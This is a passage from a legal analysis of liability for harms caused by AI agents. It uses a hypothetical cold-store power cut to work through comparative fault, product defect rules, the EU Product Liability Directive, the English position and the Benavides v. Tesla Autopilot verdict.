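Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that developers are generally in the best position to prevent harm from AI agents. They choose the training and safeguards, and they can spread the cost through their prices. Herbosch would still hold users liable when they knowingly take a risk, like a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate. An owner who had never seen the agent misread an order would have a stronger case against liability than that doctor.

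In a real case, P would be the hardest figure to establish. The tenant cannot measure how often the agent misreads instructions, while the developer may have years of test results. Herbosch cites this imbalance as a reason negligence claims over AI systems are difficult for victims.

The tenant must also show that the carelessness caused the loss. If the owner would have clicked "approve" without reading the request, the missing approval step made no difference. Negligence law usually treats causation as all or nothing, so a 60% chance that an approval step would have saved the stock would count as full causation, and a 40% chance as none. Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice, where some courts compensate a patient for a lost chance of recovery. Under that approach, a 60% chance would mean the developer's carelessness counts as causing $60,000 of the loss, before any reduction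 for the tenant's own fault.

### How a jury arrives at the percentages

Edelman reproduces a verdict form that the Supreme Court of Colorado approved for cases with one plaintiff and one defendant. The jury answers yes or no to four questions: whether the defendant was negligent, whether that negligence was a legal cause of the loss, and the same two questions about the plaintiff. If every answer is yes, the jury divides 100% of the combined negligence between the two parties. It then writes down the total damages as if the plaintiff had done nothing wrong, and the judge calculates the award from these figures.

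The form contains no guidance on how to choose the percentages. Section 8 of the apportionment volume (2000) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* lists two factors. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including how far the person knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between the conduct and the harm. According to the official comment, that strength depends on how remote the connection is, when each person acted, and whether the harm matched the risks the person had created.

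On the first factor, the owner and the tenant both knew more about this room than the product developer did. On the second, the owner's order led to the kind of harm one would expect from a careless instruction about power. The developer's default setting caused damage only when combined with that order. The tenant had the last opportunity to prevent the loss.

A jury could agree with all of this and still choose quite different numbers. Suppose it settles on 10% for the tenant, 50% for the owner and 40% for the product developer. The tenant's share is on the low side and would make most sense if the alarm had a history of going off for no reason. In a similar case, about deleted shop data, the mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues gave the victim a much larger share.

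Edelman tried to put the exercise on a firmer footing. When two parties owed the same kind of care, such as two drivers, one can measure how far each fell short and compare the shortfalls directly. When they owed different kinds, Edelman would compare the fraction of reasonable care that each failed to take:

A's share = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is A's shortfall as a fraction of the care A should have taken, and s(B) is B's shortfall, measured the same way. If the developer did 60% of the testing a reasonable company would have done, its shortfall is 40%. If the owner took 20% of the care they should have taken, their shortfall is 80%. The developer's share is then one third and the owner's is two thirds.

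The method gives a strange result once the tenant is included. The tenant only had to respond to the alarm and didn't, so the tenant's shortfall is 100%. The shares become about 18% for the developer, 36% for the owner and 45% for the tenant, just because the tenant had so little to do. Edelman acknowledges that the analysis doesn't work when care is all or nothing. Much of the care in the cold store was like that, including the approval setting, which was either on or off.

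Edelman's framework is also hard to apply to this case. It recommends fractions where each party's carelessness magnifies the effect of the other's, as smoking and asbestos do in causing lung cancer. In the cold store, one party's care could have replaced another's, since a clearer order, an approval step or a phone call would each have saved the food. For losses of that kind, Edelman recommends comparing the shortfalls in care directly, but that requires a common scale for carelessness in typing an order, designing software and answering an alarm, and no such scale exists.

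### Comparing carelessness with a defective product

If the developer's product was defective, the developer could be strictly liable even if it wasn't careless. To set the developer's share, a court would then have to compare the tenant's fault with liability that doesn't depend on fault.

In *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978), the Supreme Court of California held that a victim's carelessness can reduce damages even when the manufacturer's liability is strict. Kirk Daly died when his car hit a freeway divider, the door flew open and he was thrown out. His family blamed a badly designed door latch. General Motors replied that Daly had been drunk and had used neither the seat belt nor the door lock. The court conceded that "equitable apportionment" of the loss might be a better name than "comparative fault". It thought manufacturers would still have good reason to make safe products, because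 they can't count on the next victim being careless. It also noted that judges and juries had long made similar comparisons when a careless sailor was injured on an unseaworthy ship.

Justice Jefferson, dissenting on this point, compared the jury's task to adding a quart of milk to a three-foot metal bar and deciding what percentage of the total each represented. Justice Clark joined the majority but thought the problem was much wider. Clark wrote that if a drunk driver, a speeding driver and a driver who ran a stop sign all collide, neither logic nor experience can show how much of the loss belongs to each. In most cases, he wrote, "there is no measuring standard".

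Clark suggested that courts might instead reduce every careless victim's award by the same percentage, such as 30%, 50% or 70%. With a 30% discount, the cold-store tenant would get $70,000 whatever the jury thought of the alarm. Lawyers could predict that figure and settle more easily. But a tenant who slept through one alarm would lose as much as one who deliberately ignored ten. California kept its percentages, and Florida's current statute, *Comparative fault* (Florida Senate, 2026), also applies them to strict liability claims.

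### Parties who are not in court

The tenant might sue only the owner and the product developer. The model developer may be abroad, and the company that made the door sensor may have gone out of business. Because the percentages have to add up to 100, the defendants' shares can depend on whether the jury is allowed to give a share to a company that isn't in court.

In *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), the Supreme Court of Florida held that a share of fault can go to someone the plaintiff cannot sue. Ann Marin was a passenger in a car that her husband drove into a guardrail. She said Marie Fabre had cut in front of them. The jury found Fabre and the husband equally at fault and valued Marin's pain and other non-financial harm at $350,000. The law at the time barred Marin from suing her husband, but the court still counted his share, so she could collect only half of the $350,000 from the Fabres. It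 reasoned that the only way to determine a party's percentage of fault is to compare it with the percentages of everyone else who contributed to the accident.

Chief Justice Barkett dissented, arguing that tort law exists to make an innocent victim whole at the expense of a negligent party. The majority answered that what a defendant owes should not depend on whether the plaintiff was riding with her husband or with a friend. Both arguments have some force, but the dissent's is weaker where the victim was also careless, as the cold-store tenant was.

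Under Florida's current statute, defendants who want to blame an absent party must identify it as specifically as they can and prove at trial that its fault helped to cause the harm. Hawkins Parnell & Young's *Who Goes on the Verdict Form* adds that a party can go on the verdict form even if it is bankrupt or immune from suit. If the jury assigned 15% of the fault to the defunct sensor company, the tenant would get nothing for that part of the loss.

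### From percentages to payments

When two or more defendants are liable, each pays only its own percentage under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant, who can then claim partial repayment, called contribution, from the others. Under both rules, the court reduces a careless victim's award by the victim's own share of the fault.

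The table applies each rule to a $100,000 loss, with the tenant 10% at fault, the owner 50% and the product developer 40%. It shows who bears the loss after any contribution payments.

| Rule | Owner pays | Developer pays | Tenant bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Pure or modified, several liability | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Pure or modified, joint and several liability | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
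| Several liability, owner insolvent | $0 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability, owner insolvent | $0 | $90,000 | $10,000 |

The pure and modified systems give the same result here because the tenant's 10% share of the fault is far below any threshold. At 50%, the tenant would collect $50,000 in California or Florida but nothing in Colorado. At 51%, the tenant would collect $49,000 in California and nothing in Florida or Colorado.

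Joint liability doesn't change how the loss is finally divided if everyone can pay. It matters when the owner is insolvent and can't pay its $50,000 share. Under several liability the tenant absorbs that share, and under joint liability the developer does. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute from 1977, offers a compromise that divides the missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The tenant's fault and the developer's are in a ratio of 10 to 40, so the tenant would absorb $10,000 and the developer $40,000. That would bring the tenant's total to $20,000 and the developer's to $80,000.

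*Fabre* recounts a case in which a jury found the injured plaintiff 14% at fault, her fiancé 85% and Walt Disney World 1%. The fiancé was not a defendant, so under joint liability Disney had to pay 86% of the damages. Supporters of several liability find this absurd. A defender of joint liability would say that somebody must bear the risk that a wrongdoer can't pay, and that another wrongdoer should bear it before the victim does. This argument seems stronger when the remaining defendant was substantially at fault, as the developer was here, than when its share was 1%.

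Several states have mixed rules. *Fabre* quotes a California decision under which defendants are jointly liable for economic losses but only severally liable for harm such as pain. Spoiled food is an economic loss, so a tenant in California could collect the full $90,000 from the developer. Florida has since gone further than the statute in *Fabre* and made liability several for both kinds of loss, so the same tenant would collect only $40,000 there if the owner were insolvent.

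### The agent's own share

All these calculations assume that the jury has divided 100% of the fault among people and companies, but jurors may instead start by listing what went wrong. Suppose they put 10% on the tenant, 30% on the owner, 20% on the product developer and 40% on the agent's own misreading. The agent can't pay, so someone else has to bear its 40%.

| What happens to the agent's 40% | Tenant | Owner | Developer | Tenant receives |
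|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner takes it | 10% | 70% | 20% | $90,000 |
| The developer takes it | 10% | 30% | 60% | $90,000 |
| The court drops it and rescales the rest | 17% | 50% | 33% | $83,333 |
| The agent keeps it, with several liability | 10% | 30% | 20% | $50,000 |

The best argument for assigning the agent's 40% to the owner is that the owner would have to pay a careless employee's share. But software can't commit a wrong for which the owner could be vicariously liable. Gabison and Xian note that principals can also face claims for carelessly selecting or supervising an agent. Those are the owner's own faults, though, and the jury should already have counted them in the owner's 30%. Adding the agent's 40% on the same ground would count those faults twice.

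The product liability argument for assigning the misreading to the developer is that it is a flaw in the product. *Daly* allows a jury to weigh such a flaw against other people's carelessness. Gabison and Xian add that users may be unable to detect the flaw, or to fix it if they do. They also give the developers' reply that a company can't anticipate how every customer will use its agent. Whether a misreading counts as a defect depends on tests that are separate from negligence. This argument also risks counting the same fault twice. If the developer's 20% was for shipping an agent that doesn't ask about freezers, the misreading is largely the result of that choice and not a further fault.

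Dropping the agent's share has the most direct support in the Restatement. Section 8 assigns percentages to "each person whose legal responsibility has been established", and the agent is not a person. Rescaling then divides each remaining share by 60%. This raises all the shares by the same proportion, including the tenant's, which goes from 10% to about 17%. The tenant loses another $6,667 despite having had nothing to do with the misreading. Dividing the 40% between only the owner and the developer, in the ratio of their own shares, would avoid this. The tenant would then bear 10%, the owner 54% and the developer 36%.

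A defendant might prefer to leave the agent on the verdict form, citing the statement in *Fabre* that a jury should consider all the "entities" that contributed, whether or not the plaintiff could sue them. Under several liability, nobody would pay the agent's 40%. The comparison with *Fabre* is weak because Marin's husband, though protected from a lawsuit by his wife, was a person who owed her a duty to drive carefully, while software owes no duties. In California, the argument would also come very close to the defence, forbidden by AB 316, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

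The choice can determine whether the victim recovers anything. Suppose the tenant had ignored several alarms, and the raw shares were 35% for the tenant, 15% for the owner, 10% for the developer and 40% for the agent. If the owner or the developer takes the agent's share, the tenant stays at 35% and recovers $65,000. If the court drops the agent's share and rescales the others, the tenant rises to 58% and recovers nothing in any state with a 50% threshold.

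It would probably be better not to give the agent a share at all. A judge could tell the jury from the start to divide responsibility among the people and companies, and to treat the misreading as evidence about their conduct. The jury would then ask who made the misreading likely and who could have stopped it. Jurors might still find this difficult. When Nguyen and colleagues told participants that an AI system could not bear fault, some moved its share to the company, while others spread it among the parties or blamed the company less.

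### Thin precedent and hindsight

Lawyers usually estimate percentages from jury verdicts in similar cases, but courts have decided very few cases about AI agents, let alone ambiguous instructions to them. The nearest figures come from vehicle cases. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports a split of 67% for the driver and 33% for Tesla, but a driver who looks away from the road is not much like an owner who types a vague sentence. Until there are more verdicts, two competent lawyers could value the tenant's claim very differently, and Clark's worry about settlements applies especially strongly.

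Hindsight is a problem in all negligence cases, but it may be especially bad when people judge how an instruction was worded. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should pay for a flood precaution. About three quarters of those who judged beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. A majority of those told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

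Jurors in the cold store case would know which circuit mattered, so they might treat B as the effort of typing five words and P as close to certain. This error would mainly hurt the owner, whose mistake is visible in a single sentence, and the tenant, whose alarm turned out to be real. It would probably hurt the developer less, because the developer's carelessness lies in a default setting that never looked like a decision about this freezer. The best protection against this error is evidence from before the loss, such as the developer's figures on how often its agent misread vague orders, or the tenant's record of false alarms.

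## When a misreading counts as a product defect

In a product liability claim, the cold-store tenant would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect spoiled the food, but not that anyone had been careless.

American courts distinguish design defects, inadequate warnings and manufacturing defects. In a manufacturing defect, one copy of a product differs from the rest. A court would more naturally treat the agent's misreading as a matter of design, because every customer's copy has the same tendency to guess. The tenant could still try to call it a manufacturing defect if the developer's own rules told the agent to ask when an instruction was ambiguous.

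### The safer design

Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on products liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The claimant usually has to identify the alternative. The table compares three possible alternatives, using the invented figures from the Hand formula example: 2,000 customers with refrigeration, $2 per question and about 20 losses of $100,000 a year.

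| Alternative design | Extra questions a year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before cutting any circuit | About 4 million | Owners stop reading the questions |
| Ask before cutting refrigeration | 20,000 | Some owners approve without reading |
| Never cut refrigeration | None | Owners must switch freezers off by hand |

Asking only about refrigeration would prevent at most 20 losses, so at least 999 of every 1,000 questions would turn out to be unnecessary. A developer could make that sound absurd to a jury. But on the earlier figures, this design would cost only $7,000 for each $100,000 loss. It would therefore be worth having if it prevented more than 7% of the losses, even if most owners approved requests without reading them.

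As in negligence, the tenant also has to show that this owner would probably have read the question. That seems likely for a prompt that appears ten times a year and names the cold store. The tenant wouldn't have to show this for a design that barred the agent from refrigeration altogether, because there would be no question to read.

The product already has an approval step, so one is clearly feasible. The developer would argue that the owner could have turned it on. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), in which a reversing school bus hit a driver in a bus company's yard. The company had chosen not to buy an optional reversing alarm. The court held that a manufacturer may leave such a choice to a buyer who knows the product well, knows about the option and can weigh the risk of doing without it, provided the product is reasonably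 safe without it in some normal uses. The warehouse owner was in a worse position to choose than the bus company, which knew its own yard, because the owner knew the building but not how often the agent misread vague orders.

A design claim against the model developer would be harder. The tenant would need to show that a differently trained model would have asked about the cold store without becoming much worse at other work. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to ask better questions, which helps the tenant's case, but a product setting is much easier to explain to a jury than a change in training.

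### Expectations and warnings

Some courts ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. California lets a claimant use either this test or one that weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would help the tenant, who has none of the developer's test results.

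An ordinary user presumably expects building-management software to leave a running freezer on. The developer would cite *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which the Supreme Court of California limited the expectations test to cases where users' everyday experience lets them judge a design's safety. Few people have much experience with AI agents, but they don't need any to know that a freezer has to stay on. The test therefore seems to suit the cold-store case better than a dispute over how an agent balanced ventilation against heating costs.

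The tenant could also argue that the developer failed to warn customers. A useful warning would have described a specific risk, such as that the agent may treat a room as unused if its door stays shut. A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't help the owner recognize dangerous orders. Warnings are easy to add, but one would probably have done little here. The owner didn't read a list of switched-off circuits that evening, so a paragraph in the manual is unlikely to have changed the order, and the tenant would never have seen the manual. Under the official comment to the Restatement, a warning is also no substitute for a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have adopted.

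### Is a vague order misuse?

The developer's remaining defense is that the owner misused the product. In most American states, misuse defeats a claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. People stand on chairs, for example, so a chair maker has to consider that risk.

A vague order is much more foreseeable than that. Developers sell these products on the promise that customers can give instructions in ordinary language, which often leaves out something necessary. It would be strange to call the normal way of using a product misuse. The argument for misuse would be stronger if the owner had deliberately worded the order to ruin the tenant, or had connected refrigeration after the developer told customers not to. Even in the second case, if the software accepted a circuit labeled "cold store" without a warning, the developer could hardly claim that the connection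 was unforeseeable.

A court that rejects the misuse defence can still assign the owner a share of the fault, because an order can be both foreseeable and careless.

### Whether software is a product

These tests apply only if the agent is a product. Product liability developed around tangible goods, and the Restatement excludes services even when a business sells them. An agent that a customer rents monthly and uses over the internet looks rather like a service.

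UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes the leading decision on an AI company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed the suicide of a minor who had used the company's chatbot. A federal court in Florida let the product liability claim proceed, holding that the chatbot app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The cold-store claim is of the first kind, because the tenant complains about a missing approval step and not about anything the agent wrote.

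The decision is still fairly weak support because it came from one trial court at an early stage of the case and does not bind other courts. By the autumn of 2025, families had brought similar cases against OpenAI in California and against Character Technologies in Colorado and New York, but these also concern harm to children from conversations. A judge could accept that a chatbot is a product but hesitate to say the same of a business tool that the customer configures. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would classify AI systems as products.

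### Losses that are only money

Many agent mistakes damage nothing physical. An agent books the wrong flight, overpays a supplier or agrees to an unwanted contract, and the victim is simply poorer. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and courts in both England and the United States usually refuse to compensate it in negligence or product liability. (The term is narrower than "economic loss" in the rules on joint liability, which includes the cost of damaged property.)

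In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, a 1972 decision of the English Court of Appeal, contractors digging up a road carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The metal in the furnace lost £368 of its value, and the factory lost the £400 profit it would have made on that metal. The court awarded both sums. It refused a further £1,767 for four batches that the factory could not process while the power was off, because that metal was undamaged.

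By the same reasoning, the cold-store tenant could claim for the food and the profit on it, but not for orders they turned down the following week because they had no stock. Sebastian Heyneman's $31,000 sponsorship deal would be outside this part of the law altogether. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives another example that would be outside it, in which an AI system underestimates Christmas demand and costs a retailer millions in sales.

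The usual justification is that financial harm spreads without any obvious limit, and that businesses can allocate it among themselves by contract. This is reasonable for a retailer negotiating with a software supplier, but less convincing for an outsider who never had the chance to negotiate.

### The European Union's directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, makes clear that product liability covers software. Manufacturers are liable for defective software without proof of fault, whether customers install it or use it online by subscription. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, and so does a company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasizes. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

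A model built into an agent would probably count as a component. A victim can claim the full amount from either the maker of a defective component or the maker of the finished product, but the component maker has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design. In the cold store case, the model developer has a good argument for this defence because the product developer decided to ship the agent with approvals off.

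The rules on damage are much less generous. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain losses.

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Someone falls ill after eating food that thawed and refroze | Yes |
| Food spoils in a private household's freezer | Yes |
| A freezer used for both a home and a catering business breaks | Yes |
| An agent deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes |
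| An agent wipes a company's live database | No, because the data had a professional use |
| A tenant's commercial stock spoils | No, because the property was purely professional |
| An agent signs an unwanted $31,000 contract | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The cold-store tenant would therefore recover nothing under the Directive if the food was business stock, and $100,000 worth of food almost certainly is. The tenant would have to claim under national contract or negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place. The Directive would not cover the database deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS either.

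Suppose instead that the tenant is a private person who has lost $1,000 of food kept for the family. The agent is defective if it lacks the safety the public at large can rightly expect, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, which guides courts in interpreting the rules, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes from lack of concentration, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. These points favour the tenant, but the developer could point out that releasing a better version later, such as one that asks about freezers, does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

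The tenant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and to present it clearly. The tenant could ask for test results on vague orders, complaints from other customers and records of why the approval setting was off. This partly corrects the imbalance that Herbosch described in negligence claims.

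The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose what it should, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The preamble's example of such a malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. An agent that did what the wording of its instruction allowed is a less clear case. The tenant would do better to rely on a different presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant can show that a defect is likely. The tenant would not have to explain how the model works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

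How the law treats other people's fault may matter most when instructions are ambiguous. A third party's act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, but the victim's own fault can. The warehouse owner is a third party to the tenant's claim. With the earlier shares of 10% for the tenant, 50% for the owner and 40% for the developer, the developer would owe the tenant $900 of the $1,000, and could then try to recover part of it from the owner under national law. Under several liability in Florida, the developer would owe $400. If a householder's vague order spoils their own food, the wording counts against their claim and can reduce their compensation, though it would not reduce a neighbour's.

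The developer could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This would be difficult because there is so much published research on agents that guess instead of asking.

### A late and uneven start

The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text set the date a day later, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones. An upgrade that let a lighting agent control refrigeration might well count as substantial if the developer had not foreseen that change in its original risk assessment, but a routine bug fix would not.

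Member states had until the same date to write the rules into national law, and most were behind. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in about August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven had taken only first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Some states have probably passed laws since then. The delay matters because a victim generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

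States are not supposed to make the rules stricter or looser except where the Directive allows it, but differences are appearing. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding wording for the presumption based on excessive difficulty. Finland also plans to keep denying manufacturers the defence that the defect was undiscoverable, as the Directive permits.

A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped more with the actual cold-store case. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI systems easier to prove, for businesses as well as individuals, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied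 that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm, though, and does not give the tenant a claim for compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, another supporter of new legislation, about how hard it is to assign responsibility among the many companies behind an AI system.

### England and Wales

English law still generally limits strict product liability to physical products. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement concludes that the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes that liability, will generally cover AI only as part of a physical product. Clyde & Co contrast a smart fridge, which the Act may cover, with standalone AI software, which it probably doesn't. The building-management agent is a software subscription, so the tenant would have to rely on the lease or prove negligence.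 If nobody broke a contract or was careless, the tenant bears the loss, under the statement's principle that "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

The taskforce published the final statement on 7 July 2026 after consulting on a draft, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement is an expert opinion on how existing law applies and does not bind judges, but courts will probably take it seriously because the taskforce's chair, Geoffrey Vos, is one of the country's most senior judges.

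English and EU law differ less here than the rule about where losses fall might suggest. Freshfields report that the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Switching off the wrong circuit is a foreseeable kind of mistake for an agent. The taskforce is more doubtful that developers of general-purpose models would be liable, because it is hard to foresee every use of such a model. A&O Shearman add that a product developer may be more likely to owe outsiders a duty of care if it has already issued updates to deal with safety risks. They call this surprising, since it seems to penalize developers for being careful, but they expect the risk of liability for failing to update to outweigh the incentive not to issue updates.

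The taskforce's reasoning about misuse would not help the product developer much, because the warehouse owner made no decision to harm anyone. The taskforce compares AI developers to a knife manufacturer, who is generally not liable when a criminal stabs someone, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation.

Law firms have drawn somewhat different conclusions about how autonomy affects developers' liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A&O Shearman note the taskforce's concession that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. These can both be true, because greater autonomy leaves the user with less control, which supports holding the developer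 liable, but also makes particular acts harder to foresee and to trace to anyone's carelessness. Poor records might count against the developer in such a case, since the taskforce thinks courts could draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep relevant information.

Parliament may eventually change the scope of product liability. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes treating software and AI systems as products even when suppliers deliver them digitally. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect, compensation for lost data, and protection for property with both private and professional uses. The property proposal would apparently still exclude the stock in the cold store. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027.

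## What courts have done with automated vehicle crashes

Courts have hardly begun to divide fault for harm caused by AI agents, but they have dealt with crashes of partly automated cars for years. In one case, a jury had to assign percentages of fault to the driver and to the company whose automated system was steering the car.

How much a court expects of the driver depends on how much of the driving the car does. SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, ranks automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, a form of driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road throughout and take over whenever necessary. Tesla's Autopilot is an example. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions and the person may look away, but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within certain limits, such as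 the cities where Waymo runs its robotaxis.

### The crash in Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, hoping its automated features would help with a 100-mile drive to Key Largo, Florida. On April 25 he was driving in the dark on a two-lane rural road near Key Largo with Autopilot on. The cruise control was limited to 45 miles an hour on roads like this one, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 while Autopilot kept steering. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction, where the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

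In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida reviewed the evidence to decide which claims could go to trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and didn't brake. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled the car's emergency braking.

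McGee had a record of inattention. If a driver ignores repeated warnings, Autopilot's steering becomes unavailable for the rest of the drive, which Tesla calls a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often got around them by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. Tesla had data showing this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. McGee accepted that watching for stop signs was his job, but he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

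### What the two sides argued

The Benavides family and Angulo settled separately with McGee and took Tesla to trial. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, points out in a brief supporting Tesla that the trial covered only strict liability. The plaintiffs therefore had to prove a defect but not carelessness.

They argued that the car should have had three more features: a geofence to keep Autopilot off roads it wasn't designed for, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists these features while arguing against them.

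Tesla replied that no car in 2019 could have prevented this crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that if a car brakes for objects outside its lane, it will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. That is a reasonable objection to the braking feature, but not to the geofence. The plaintiffs' experts testified that General Motors already limited its rival system, Super Cruise, to suitable roads. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, had recommended such limits in 2017. Tesla wrote in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet McGee was able to use it on a county road.

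Tesla also argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. Bloom held that an injury can have several legal causes if each contributed substantially, and that a jury could find that Autopilot's design had led McGee to stop paying attention. On the claim that Tesla had not warned drivers properly, she similarly reasoned that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking, but that it was less obvious that drivers could not rely on a system called Autopilot to avoid a collision.

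### The verdict and the arithmetic

In August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence had both caused the harm. It put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The payments below follow from the jury's awards, as reported in *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett.

| | Jury's figure | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
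| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| All compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

McGee's 67% of the compensation came to about $86.4 million. Tesla owes none of that, because under Florida law each wrongdoer pays only its own share. The terms of McGee's settlement are not public, but few drivers could pay anything close to that much.

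Punitive damages penalize Tesla's own conduct, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them. Tesla therefore owes almost twice what the jury thought the whole injury was worth, although the jury held it responsible for only a third. The Washington Legal Foundation objects that the jury made no specific findings about how culpable Tesla was. But according to Hanson Bridgett, jurors could award punitive damages only if they found clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so they must have thought Tesla's conduct was much worse than selling a car with an innocent flaw.

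### The appeal

Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. After the trial, Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

On July 9, 2026 the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If it does neither, they want it to remove the punitive damages or reduce them to three times the compensation Tesla itself owes. They argue that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation.

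The request for a reduction depends on how one reads Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is three times the compensation. If the cap is based on the full $129 million, it is $387 million, well above the punitive award. If it is based only on Tesla's share, it is about $128 million, which would reduce Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. Tesla argues that the US Constitution allows no more in punitive damages than in compensation, which, applied to its share, would make the total about $85 million.

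The Washington Legal Foundation wants a broader rule, under which a manufacturer would owe no punitive damages in a strict liability case if someone else bore most of the fault. It relies partly on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, a developer could avoid punitive damages whenever jurors put most of the blame on the user, even if the developer had knowingly sold a dangerous product.

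The appeal is still pending in the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). A Florida bill that would have limited manufacturers' liability for these systems died in committee in March 2026, but Electrek notes that its sponsor can file it again.

### If the driver had been the victim

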